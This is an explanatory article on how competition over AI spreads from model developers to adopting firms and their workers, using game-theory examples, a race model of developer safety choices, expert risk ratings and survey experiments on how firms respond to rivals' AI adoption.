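# How competition over AI spreads to companies, product teams and workers

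## What turns competition over AI into a race

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or actions on request. Developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build the models. Adopters, such as banks and makers of tax software, use models in their own work or products, whether or not they also build them. Adopters competed with one another before AI, and AI gives them a new way to compete. Competition turns into a race when each party speeds up, or does more, mainly because its rivals do. A race can spread between companies, and then to the product teams and workers inside them. Some races benefit customers, but others leave the participants worse off, even though nobody intended harm.

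Competition over AI takes place at three levels. Developers race to build better models and release them first. Adopters race to put those models to use. Within each adopting organization, employees compete for pay and promotion, and their use of AI can affect who gets them. These levels are connected because a developer's new release changes what every adopter can buy, and managers who worry about a rival firm pass that worry on to their staff. But evidence about one level does not establish what happens at another, because a developer that shortens its safety testing is competing against different rivals, and for different rewards, than an accountant who stays late to master a new tool.

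### How the developers' race reaches adopters

The current race among AI developers began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Google and Meta had research systems that many observers thought were as good or better, but they had kept most of them from the public for fear of offence or liability. Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific research, after three days of criticism from scholars. In January 2023, Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* carried a prediction that this restraint could now erode, and reports that Google had declared a "code red" to ship AI products more aggressively. It also described how the image generator Stable Diffusion, a smaller rival with far fewer limits, drew attention away from OpenAI's Dall-E 2, which had built-in guardrails.

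By October 2026 the same pressure also concerned investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic is claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. He also thinks Anthropic treats most of its ideas for pacing the technology as useless unless the whole industry takes part.

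This race reaches adopters through the products developers sell. A developer has no reason to reserve its product for one bank or one auditor, so it sells to all of them. The accounting and consulting firm PwC announced on 14 May 2026 that it would roll out Claude tools, first to teams in the United States and eventually to hundreds of thousands of people (Anthropic, *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology, execute deals*, 2026). Five days later, Anthropic's *KPMG integrates Claude across its core business and workforce* (2026) announced access for all of the more than 276,000 people at KPMG, a direct rival of PwC. Deloitte, another rival, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 people, according to Anthropic, and Accenture has offered Anthropic's coding tool to tens of thousands of its developers.

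The announcements show that none of the four firms can count on exclusive access to the tool. But they come from the seller, and access does not guarantee use. They also don't show that KPMG acted because PwC had, even though they came only five days apart. PwC was expanding an existing alliance, and KPMG was building on two years of use in its American firm.

Jay Barney, a scholar of business strategy, argues in the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage* that every firm in a field will have to respond to AI and none will keep an edge from it, because all of them can get the same AI. For example, companies that ask it for seven ideas for a new toothbrush will all get about the same seven. Barney and Martin Reeves of the Boston Consulting Group point to the steam engine, the electric motor and the personal computer, which raised productivity enormously but gave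 few users a lasting lead, since nearly every enterprise had to adopt them. They expect generative AI to remove advantages more often than it creates them, except that a firm with an advantage rivals cannot copy with AI may get more out of that advantage than before. Their argument rests on history and on how the tools are sold, and nobody has yet measured how long an adopter's lead lasts.

New models arrive every few months, which shortens the lead further, and the gains can be large. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's S-1, that one model cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with its predecessor. A firm may spend a year fitting its work around the older model, while a rival that waited can start with the cheaper one. The early firm keeps what its staff learned, which may be worth a good deal, but the tool no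 longer gives it an advantage.

Short leads reduce what a firm gains by adopting an AI tool early, but they don't reduce what it would lose by being the only firm without one. The threat of that loss can keep firms across an industry adopting AI even when none of them expects to come out ahead.

### Two firms with the same choice

An example from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, shows the pressure precisely. Two rival firms each choose whether to hold back with a new AI tool, testing it and introducing it slowly, or rush it out. The table gives their profits in arbitrary units, with Firm 1's profit first.

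| | Firm 2 holds back | Firm 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm 1 rushes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm 2 holds back, Firm 1 earns 3 by holding back and 5 by rushing. If Firm 2 rushes, Firm 1 earns 0 by holding back and 1 by rushing. Firm 1 earns more by rushing in both cases, so rushing is its dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a party whatever the others choose. Firm 2 faces the same payoffs, so both rush and each earns 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party has a dominant strategy but all of them prefer the result of mutual restraint. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The name comes from a story about two suspects who are interrogated separately, each of whom does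 better by betraying the other.

Rushing makes sense for each firm but lowers their joint profit, because neither firm counts the loss it causes the other. That loss is an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. When Firm 2 rushes and Firm 1 does not, Firm 2 gains 2 and Firm 1 loses 3, so their joint profit falls from 6 to 5. The managers of Firm 2 have no reason to count Firm 1's loss. When Firm 1 then rushes as well, it gains 1 and Firm 2 loses 4, so the joint profit falls to 2.

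The game changes if a lone rusher earns 2 instead of 5, perhaps because its hurried tool makes mistakes and customers can switch to a careful competitor. Firm 1 then does better to hold back if Firm 2 holds back (3 against 2), but still does better to rush if Firm 2 rushes (1 against 0). Each firm now prefers to do what the other does. Economists speak of strategic complementarity when one firm doing more of something makes its rivals want to do more of it too, and they call this particular case a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, in which both firms hold back or both rush. They can get stuck rushing, which is worse for both, simply because each expects the other to rush.

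Talk helps in the coordination game. If Firm 2 announces that it will hold back, and Firm 1 believes it, then Firm 1 wants to hold back as well, and Firm 2 has no reason to break its word. A firm that holds back while its rival rushes still ends up with 0, so it helps if each can check on the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same announcement doesn't prevent a race, because a firm that believes its rival will hold back can earn 5 by rushing. A promise of restraint can work there only if the firms face each other repeatedly or can bind themselves by an agreement.

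A manager who says the firm must hurry because everyone else is hurrying could be in either a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. If the firm were certain that its rivals were holding back, it would slow down in the coordination game but rush anyway in the prisoner's dilemma, with more to gain from rushing.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a coordination game. Their players are two countries, each of which can pursue human-level AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for disasters such as losing control of the system. A country at the normal pace beats an accelerating one with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating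 alone therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c and in a coordination game if it is smaller.

For instance, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. A shared cost of 1 leaves the countries in the dilemma, while a shared cost of 3 takes them out of it. The result applies to companies only to the extent that the company that hurries pays for the damage itself. An adopter that ships a faulty tool mostly hurts its own customers, so c may be close to zero for its managers. The dilemma is therefore probably the more common of the two games among adopters.

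Researchers were modelling races between AI developers years before ChatGPT. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends an early model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each developer has a capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, the highest score wins, and the winner's safety is the probability that no disaster follows. The leader picks the highest level of safety that doesn't give the runner-up a reason to cut its own safety and overtake. If everyone's capabilities are public, that level is the leader's margin in capability divided by "enmity", a number for how bad a developer thinks losing is compared with a disaster. With an enmity of 0.8, a margin of 0.2 gives a safety of 0.25, and so a 75% chance of disaster, while a margin of 0.8 or more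 allows full safety. Closer races are therefore more dangerous in this model, and telling developers more about their relative capabilities can raise the overall risk. The Anh Han and colleagues later modelled firms that learn from one another instead of calculating their best strategy, and found that these firms often ignored safety norms when no policy gave them a reason to comply.

### Telling an arms race from ordinary competition

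Two firms can be in a prisoner's dilemma without making anyone else worse off. The table includes only the firms' profits, and customers may well gain from the rush. Sellers who undercut each other's prices are also in a prisoner's dilemma, and one purpose of antitrust law is to keep them in it by forbidding agreements between competitors that restrict competition.

An arms race is a race in which the rivals' efforts largely cancel out, so they bear the burden of competing but gain little on one another. To recognise one, it helps to ask whether the effort cancels out once every rival has made it, and who bears the burden.

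Two insurers are in ordinary competition if both use AI to handle claims more cheaply and both cut their premiums. Neither wins customers from the other, and each may complain that the software has done nothing for its profits, but policyholders now pay less for the same cover. The insurers pay for the software, and some of their staff may lose their jobs as part of the savings.

Then both insurers use AI to produce ten times as many advertisements. If their market shares don't change, the two campaigns have cancelled each other out, and the insurers must absorb the extra cost or pass it on in premiums. This is the simplest kind of arms race, but the effects seldom cancel out completely. An advertisement that persuades an uninsured family to buy cover has an effect that the rival's advertisement doesn't undo, so the answer to the first question is usually a matter of degree.

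Finally, each insurer skips a month of testing on the system that decides claims, in order to launch before the other. Because both skip it, neither gains a lead, but their systems are more likely to refuse valid claims, and policyholders bear most of that harm. The skipped testing combines an arms race with an externality, which makes it harder to end than the advertising war. Advertising spending appears in the insurers' own accounts every quarter, so both have a reason to want a truce. The harm to policyholders may never appear there, or may appear only years later as lawsuits.

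### How experts rate the danger

The fullest attempt to quantify the danger is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) had condensed from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier lists in *The AI Risk Repository*. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), which meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

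"Competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest mean severity, at 3.49. If companies and governments carry on as they do now, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from it at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). If they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk, the estimate drops to 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk in the study. Saeri and colleagues did not specify those efforts, so the experts may have had different policies in mind. A risk with a high starting estimate also has more room to fall.

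These ratings come only from the 68 experts who claimed to know about competitive dynamics. People who specialise in a danger tend to rate it highly, and research on forecasting has found that they often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. The category is also hard to rate because a race causes harm through other risks on the same list, such as the release of a system that helps people build weapons. It covers developers and states that rush out unsafe systems, and the experts did not rate a race among adopters.

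In their written comments, the experts disagreed in a way that the averages don't show. One expected firms to release models even when they privately thought serious harm probable, as car and chemical makers have done, because the winner takes everything. Another thought developers could make the race less intense quite easily, since they all want to avoid an accident on the scale of the 1979 one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the US, and the backlash that would follow. "It only requires a little bit of coordination", this expert wrote. In the two-firm example, they disagree about whether a firm that rushes alone earns 5 or 2.

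## How one firm's adoption moves its rivals

Fear of being the one firm without a tool can spread AI through an industry only if firms respond to what their rivals do. Managers often say their firms do, but this is harder to demonstrate, because firms that ignore one another can still adopt the same technology at the same time.

Suppose two haulage companies in one town both buy an AI route planner in March. One may have copied the other, or both may have reacted to a common cause, which economists call a shared shock. Harvard's D3, a business research institute, gives the examples of a new tax break and a labour shortage. If the companies watch each other, each one's decision is both a cause and an effect of the other's. The timing of the purchases is therefore not enough to work out how much one company's decision would have changed if only the other had acted differently.

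*Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies* maps the links between the websites of more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. It finds that AI adopters cluster in certain regions and industries and have close ties to other firms that know about AI. This pattern could come from contagion between firms, or from firms with technical staff settling near one another and linking to one another's sites before any of them used AI. More data of this kind wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

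An experiment can separate these explanations. Researchers can't make a firm's rivals adopt AI, but they can change the firm's beliefs about how many have adopted it. If they choose at random which firms to tell the true adoption rate, tax breaks and labour shortages affect informed and uninformed firms alike. Any difference between the two groups' later plans, beyond what chance would produce, then comes from the information.

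### What firms did when they heard the true figures

In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in the Bank of Italy's yearly survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered. Each first guessed what share of firms of similar size in its sector already used robots or AI. The researchers then showed a random half of the firms the actual share, calculated from the previous year's survey for 22 groups of firms. Finally, every firm said what share of its competitors it expected to use these technologies by 2027, and whether it planned to use robots, predictive AI or generative AI by then.

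Managers' guesses of the share of rivals adopting AI were too low by 24.6 percentage points on average. Some of that gap may come from how adoption was defined. The "actual" share included firms that were only experimenting or had planned to adopt by the end of 2024, so a manager who counted only rivals with working systems would have guessed lower without being mistaken about them. Most firms also answered online, where they could go back and correct their guess after seeing the actual figure, and some evidently did, so the average gap was calculated only from firms that saw no figure.

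Firms that saw the figure expected 27.4% of their competitors to adopt by 2027, compared with 19.3% among the other firms. Of the firms that saw it, 44.3% planned to use robots themselves, compared with 37.6% of the rest. If the information had no effect, a difference that large in robot plans would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Dividing the rise in robot plans by the rise in expectations gives roughly 0.8 points of extra robot adoption for each extra point of adoption expected among rivals. The paper's estimate, which compares firms that had made equally large mistakes, is 0.704.

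Plans to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 points and plans to use generative AI fell by 0.2, but neither change was statistically significant. Firms may still respond to their rivals' AI, since the 90% confidence intervals include rises of up to 7.4 and 5.1 points, about as large as the effect on plans for robots. Cullen and colleagues suggest that plans for AI had less room to increase, since about half of the firms already planned to use it, and that a rival's AI experiment may seem less urgent than a rival's working robots. The message may also have mattered, because it gave a single figure for robots and AI together, which a maker of machine parts could easily have taken as news about robots.

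*Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment on AI alone, which used a European Central Bank survey of 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries in late 2025. Each firm guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI, first in its own country and then in Germany, France and Italy combined. Half of the firms then learned both true figures. Finally, all the firms estimated what share of similar firms would invest in AI over the next 12 months, and what percentage of their own investment they would spend on it.

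Firms again guessed too low, by 14 points for their own country and by 7 for the three large ones. In every country, they believed the big three were ahead of them, although six of the twelve countries were ahead of the big three's average. Firms that heard the figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment into AI, compared with 8.33% among firms that did not. The two groups had reported almost the same use of AI beforehand.

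Every informed firm heard both figures, so the researchers had to separate the two effects using differences in the firms' mistakes. For example, one firm might have been nearly right about its own country but far too low about the big three, and another the reverse. Each extra percentage point in a firm's expected share of domestic peers investing in AI raised its own planned AI share by 0.570 points. The estimate for foreign peers was −0.224, which is not distinguishable from zero. So a Dutch wholesaler probably responds much more to other Dutch wholesalers than to German ones, even though the EU's single market lets both compete for its customers.

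The two experiments measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about AI. Cullen and colleagues asked whether a firm planned to use AI, while Baumann and colleagues asked how much of its investment would go to AI. When Baumann and colleagues reduced the answers to yes or no, the slope was 0.544, and its margin of error included zero. So neither experiment establishes that news about rivals leads firms without AI to adopt it. The clear effect is on how much firms plan to invest, and about three quarters of the firms in the European survey planned to invest something even without the news.

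### How a small push can grow

A reaction function gives a firm's best choice for each thing its rivals might do. Baumann and colleagues derive theirs from a simple model of profit, in which a firm that adopts an amount k of AI earns A × k − k²/2. A is the return on each unit, and k²/2 is the cost of adoption, which grows faster than k because each unit is harder to fit into the business than the last. The firm should keep adopting until the next unit costs as much as it returns, at k = A.

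The return depends on how productive the technology is, ω, and on how much other firms adopt on average, K. The firm knows neither for certain and has to act on what it expects, written E. If all the firms are in one country, its choice is

k = (1 − λ) × E(ω) + λ × E(K)

where λ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that sets how much other firms' adoption matters. When λ is above zero, a firm that expects more adoption by others adopts more itself. This is strategic complementarity, and it lets a small push grow.

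Suppose a subsidy would lead each firm to raise its AI investment by 1 point if no other firm changed its own. With a slope of 0.57, each firm adds 0.57 of a point in response to the others' increase, then about 0.32 (0.57 × 0.57) in response to that addition, then 0.19, and so on. Each firm's total increase is 1/(1 − 0.57), or about 2.3 points, and more than half of it comes from firms responding to one another. If only one firm in ten receives the subsidy, investment rises by 1.13 points at the subsidised firms and by 0.13 points at the others.

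Baumann and colleagues don't calculate this multiplier, and it depends on several assumptions that may not hold:

- **The same quantity goes in and comes out.** The estimate of 0.570 links the share of peers that invest to the share of the firm's own investment that goes to AI. If every firm in an industry already invests a little and each raises AI's share from 8% to 9%, the number of firms investing stays the same. Read literally, the chain would stop after one step.
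- **Firms notice what their rivals do and believe it.** In the experiment, firms gave the new domestic figure only about a third of the weight when they revised their view. Each point by which it exceeded their guess raised their own planned AI share by 0.14 points. With that slope, a push of 1 point would end at only about 1.16.
- **The slope is accurate, and the same for all firms at every level of adoption.** The 95% confidence interval around 0.570 runs from about 0.24 to 0.90, which puts the final effect anywhere between 1.3 and almost 10 points.
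- **Rivals' extra adoption has the same effect whatever caused it.** In the experiment, firms could take the figure as a sign that AI works. If they know that a subsidy lies behind their rivals' investment, they have less reason to draw that conclusion, and should respond less.

The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size. Even if firms adopt more when their rivals do, they are not necessarily in a prisoner's dilemma. In the two-firm example, rushing was each firm's dominant strategy, so news about the rival would not have changed its choice, and an experiment would have found no effect. Firms in a dilemma may thus show no response to rivals, as with AI in Italy. A positive response fits a coordination game better, but it also fits firms that all benefit from adopting together.

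### Fear of falling behind and learning from others

A firm that hears how many rivals use AI may fear losing customers to them, or it may infer that a tool so many similar firms have paid for probably works. Only the fear produces a race. If all the rivals dropped the tool for reasons unrelated to its quality, a firm that had adopted it out of fear would no longer feel pressure to use it, while a firm that had learned the tool was useful would keep it.

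Adoption by others can also make a technology more useful, even without rivalry. UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?* gives the example of electricity. If only a handful of factories had installed it in the early 1900s, there would have been little reason to train electricians. Similarly, a firm may find it easier to hire people who know an AI tool once its competitors use it. The model's λ covers both this benefit and competitive pressure.

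Cullen and colleagues compared markets to test whether fear of rivals drives the response. A monopolist has no rivals to fear, but it can still learn from similar firms elsewhere. A response driven by fear should be strongest where many firms compete and weakest where a few dominate. The researchers didn't find this pattern. The response for robots was somewhat larger in concentrated markets and among firms that charge well above their costs, though these differences were within the margin of error. They conclude that learning must account for part of the effect.

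In the European experiment, by contrast, the domestic slope was larger in less concentrated markets (0.803) than in more concentrated ones (0.418), and larger for firms with low sales than for those with high sales. Baumann and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence of competition, but they warn that the estimate for less concentrated markets is unreliable. The slope is the change in plans divided by the change in beliefs, and in those markets the domestic figure changed beliefs about domestic peers relatively little. Its effect on plans was nearly the same in both kinds of market, at 0.144 points per point of correction in the less concentrated ones and 0.135 in the others. This gives little support to the idea that fear was stronger where more firms competed.

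Market concentration is a rough measure of rivalry. Two supermarkets in the same town may watch each other more closely than forty restaurants do. The contrast between domestic and foreign peers is also hard to interpret. Domestic peers compete more directly for the firm's customers, but they also work under the same laws and in the same language, so their choices are better evidence of whether a tool would suit the firm.

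A German experiment recorded what firms did as well as what they planned. Under the design registered in *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff 2024), about 6,000 firms would be split into three equal groups. One group would receive no information, one would read about studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, and one would learn how widely firms in its own industry used AI. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff 2025) reports that the information about competitors led firms that already used AI to cut their prices and made firms that did not yet use it more optimistic about their business.

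One would expect a firm to cut its prices if it thinks its rivals' costs are falling too. Fear is a weaker explanation for the optimism, since a firm that has just discovered it is behind ought to expect worse business. These firms may instead have taken the news as a sign that they could also gain from AI. Not all firms fear their competitors, and Cullen and colleagues cite an experiment on management training in Ethiopia in which firms did not feel threatened by competition.

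Fear and learning probably both contribute to the response, but these experiments can't measure how much each contributes. A manager's explanation may not show which is at work, because "our competitors are all doing this" can express either.

### From plans to purchases

The Italian and European results concern plans, which executives stated in the same survey in which they had just learned about their rivals. Stating a plan doesn't commit a firm to it, and plans can fall through when budgets shrink or projects fail. Some respondents may also have named a higher figure because they thought one was expected. Cullen and colleagues consider this last explanation unlikely in their own study, since it should have raised the answers about AI as well as those about robots. The same argument can't be made for the European experiment, which asked only about AI.

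The European question was also about AI's share of investment, which a firm can raise by cutting other projects, without spending more overall. "AI" in both surveys covered more than generative AI, so the results don't show how firms respond to rivals' use of chatbots or coding tools in particular.

A follow-up could show how many of the plans became purchases. Cullen (2025), in *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, registered a second survey of the Italian firms, to be run about 12 months after the first and combined with official records such as employment data. The February 2026 version of the Italian study uses only the 2025 answers.

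Menkhoff did follow firms over time, and found that those given information were more likely to have adopted AI a year later if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. This makes sense, because information shouldn't change much when the person who receives it can't act on it. But the increase in adoption followed from a stronger belief in AI's productivity, which both messages had produced. The result is therefore good evidence that learning about AI leads firms to adopt it, but much weaker evidence that fear does.

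Reading a sentence in a survey also puts only mild pressure on managers. They more often hear about rivals' AI when they lose a contract, or when a developer announces a deal like those with PwC and KPMG. Such news is more vivid than an industry average and more selective, because firms are more likely to announce the tools they introduce than the ones they abandon. The experiments used accurate figures, so they don't show how firms respond to exaggerated ones.

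### Whether most firms are too slow

Some people who study or advise firms think that firms respond too little to AI. Cullen and colleagues argue that firms underinvest partly because they don't realise how many of their competitors have adopted advanced technologies. Like Baumann and colleagues, they suggest that governments could run cheap information campaigns. In *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports the argument of Ryan McManus, who advises company boards on AI, that companies outside the AI laboratories should move faster. McManus warns cautious managers that they have "competitors that won't wait", and blames the slow pace on a shortage of skilled people as well as caution and "self-protection".

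AI use by American businesses has grown fast from a low level. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% of businesses told the US Census Bureau in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%. The Bureau then broadened its question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the figure to about 18%, so the older and newer figures aren't comparable. On the broader question, use grew from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

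Larger firms are well ahead in using AI. In Census Bureau figures released on 22 October 2026 and averaged over six surveys, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). But among large listed US companies, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds very aggressive adoption in the technology sector and slow but accelerating adoption elsewhere.

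Other surveys find much higher rates of AI use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The Census Bureau counts businesses with as few as one employee and asks only about the previous two weeks, which probably explains part of the difference. But a firm can count as a user even if it uses AI very little. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. In the European survey, 70% of firms used AI to some extent in late 2025, but only 9% used it significantly.

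By the Census Bureau's count, about three quarters of American businesses had not used AI in the previous two weeks, and much of the use elsewhere is light. These figures do not suggest an economy-wide rush. Individual industries may still be racing, because a race depends on why firms adopt AI, and pressure from one close rival can make a firm hurry even when most others have barely begun. The pressure may also be growing. Il Sole 24 Ore, citing the European Central Bank's blog, reports that almost half of the eurozone firms that did not use AI in 2025 planned to invest in it in 2026.

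McManus's warning about competitors gives one firm a reason to hurry. It doesn't show that firms as a group are too slow, since some of the faster firm's gains may be business taken from rivals. McManus also acknowledges that haste can be expensive. Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers, but the systems fell short. The company had to rehire experienced engineers, who trained the systems and mentored younger staff, and it later returned to the top of an industry quality ranking.

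Whether firms together adopt too slowly or too quickly depends on which of two externalities is larger. An early adopter that finds out whether a tool works also informs its rivals, often for free. It has no reason to count their benefit, so firms may wait for one another and adopt later than would be best for them all. Fear of falling behind has the opposite effect. As in the two-firm example, an adopter doesn't count its rivals' loss, so firms may adopt sooner, or spend more, than they would if they decided together. A government campaign that publicised adoption rates would encourage firms that are waiting for proof, but it would also put more pressure on those that are afraid of being last.

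## Who gains when every rival has the same tools

A firm that adopts AI to keep up with its rivals ignores both the loss it causes them and the gain to its customers. The main objection to calling the race an arms race is that customers can gain even when neither firm does, as with the two insurers that both cut their premiums.

### A race that lowers prices

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. An AI tool cuts the unit cost to 20 for a fixed fee of 400.

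Without the tool, a firm's profit per unit is 60 minus the two firms' combined output. Its total profit is highest when it makes half of what remains after subtracting its rival's output from 60. Both firms can do this only if each makes 20 units. The price is then 60, and each firm earns 20 per unit, or 400 in total. If both have the tool, profit per unit before the fee is 80 minus their combined output. Each firm then makes 26.7 units, the price falls to 46.7, and each earns 711 before the fee and 311 after it.

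| | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither adopts** | 60 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| **Only Firm 1 adopts** | 53.3 | 711 | 178 | 289 |
| **Both adopt** | 46.7 | 311 | 311 | 622 |

Firm 1 earns more with the tool than without it, both when Firm 2 has it (311 against 178) and when Firm 2 does not (711 against 400). The same is true of Firm 2, so both adopt it, and each earns 89 less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the firms, but customers gain. They save 13.3 on each of the 40 units they bought before, a total of 533, and buy 13.3 more units, which are worth 89 more to them than they pay. Customers therefore gain 622 while the firms together lose 178, a net gain of 444.

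The second firm to adopt gains 133, costs its rival 400 and saves customers 333. The firm considers only its own gain, but its effects on the rival and customers nearly cancel out, so its purchase does slightly more good than harm. If the fee were 500, the firm would still buy because it would gain 33, even though customers and firms together would be better off if it didn't. If the fee were below 311, both firms would end up richer and there would be no dilemma.

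The tool is also worth less to a firm whose rival already has it (133) than to one whose rival does not (311), so the two firms' investments are not strategic complements. If this kind of cost-cutting were the only influence on firms' plans, they would become less eager to invest on hearing that their rivals had. The firms in the European survey became more eager, which suggests that learning, easier hiring or some other kind of competition also affected their plans.

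### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out workers. The firms spend 1,600 on production before they adopt (40 units at 40 each) and 1,067 afterwards. If the whole difference of 533 was wages, and the workers who lost them found no other work, their loss would exceed the 444 that customers and firms gain. If they soon found jobs that paid as well, they would lose little. Lost wages can also reduce spending at other firms.

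Some of these losses are hard to see because they fall on people whom a firm never hires. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) compared employment at Danish firms that first used AI in 2023, and at non-adopters, with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at adopters had fallen 11% further below trend than at non-adopters. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which hired less rather than laying people off. Wages did not change, and the effect was too small to show in employment across the economy.

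The example also assumes that the product stays the same. Suppose the AI introduces a hidden fault that costs customers 12 for each unit they buy. They buy 53.3 units and lose 640, more than the 622 they gained from the lower price. If they could see the fault, they would pay less, and the firms would have a reason to fix it. When the harm falls on someone who isn't a customer, the price may not reflect it at all.

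### Computers raised productivity but not profits

Economists faced a similar puzzle with computers. In *Productivity without Profit*, Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1996) studied information technology spending at 370 large firms. They found that the technology had increased productivity and created substantial value for consumers but had not given firms unusually high profits, and they saw no contradiction in this. The two-firm example would show the same pattern with a fee of 311. Production would be cheaper and prices lower, but each firm would still make a profit of 400.

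Brynjolfsson (1996), in *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare*, gives competition as a reason firms may not keep all the value they create. A study of only company profits and revenues can therefore miss much of what a technology is worth. He proposed measuring consumers' surplus instead, which is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. The customers' gain of 622 in the example is an increase in this surplus.

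This history only partly supports the objection. The firms' profits didn't rise, but they didn't fall either, so the finding doesn't show that the firms were in a prisoner's dilemma. An average over 370 firms can also hide large gains at some and losses at others.

### Returns to AI so far

Executives report small gains from AI up to the end of 2025. Yotzov and colleagues estimated from executives' answers in the survey of nearly 6,000 firms in four countries that AI had raised sales per employee by an average of 0.29% over three years. The same executives expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% over the next three.

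Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives about the effects of AI, mostly in late 2025. When asked directly how AI affected output per worker, the executives estimated an average gain of 1.8% for 2025. When the researchers instead subtracted the executives' estimates of AI's effect on staff numbers from their estimates of its effect on revenue, the gain was only 0.6%. For 2026, the executives expected a gain of 3.0% when asked directly, but their answers on revenue and staff implied 1.8%.

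Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delayed revenue and quality improvements that don't yet show up in revenue. In each sector, the gain executives reported for 2025 was close to the one implied for 2026, which is consistent with revenue following about a year later. Competition could produce a similar gap. When both firms in the example adopt, output rises by a third, but revenue rises only 3.7%, from 2,400 to 2,489, because the price falls. A measure based on revenue would miss most of the increase, and the missed part would go to customers. The survey can't separate these explanations. Firms would eventually receive delayed revenue, but not the gains passed to customers through lower prices.

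Surveys on AI and profit have mixed results. The Belfer Center's *The AI Value Levers* collects several of them. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 39% of companies saw some positive effect on operating profit, but for most of them it was less than 5% of that profit. Deloitte found that 40% had reduced costs and 20% had raised revenue. In a Wharton School study, 74% reported a positive return on generative AI, but one of its authors said the figure was best seen as reflecting the "vibe" rather than an objective financial measure. According to the title of an opinion article by Loran (2026), 80% of employees feel more productive from AI, but only 37% of companies see it in profit.

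Company accounts are less prone to wishful thinking than survey answers. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* used a language model to score how deeply each firm used AI, based on its annual reports from 2016 to 2025. Profit margins followed a J-curve, dipping as firms began to adopt AI and rising among those that had built it deeply into their business. Revenue per employee showed no significant link with adoption. The study doesn't claim that AI caused the higher margins. One good reason for caution is that technology companies made up two thirds of the heaviest adopters in 2025, and some of them, such as Meta, build AI as well as use it. A company that sells AI tools may do well even if its customers do not.

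Gains can also disappear inside a firm before they reach customers or shareholders. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined records of 300 million work events, including code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the output of finished software did not rise as much. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back for correction. These firms pay for the tool but have little saving to pass on.

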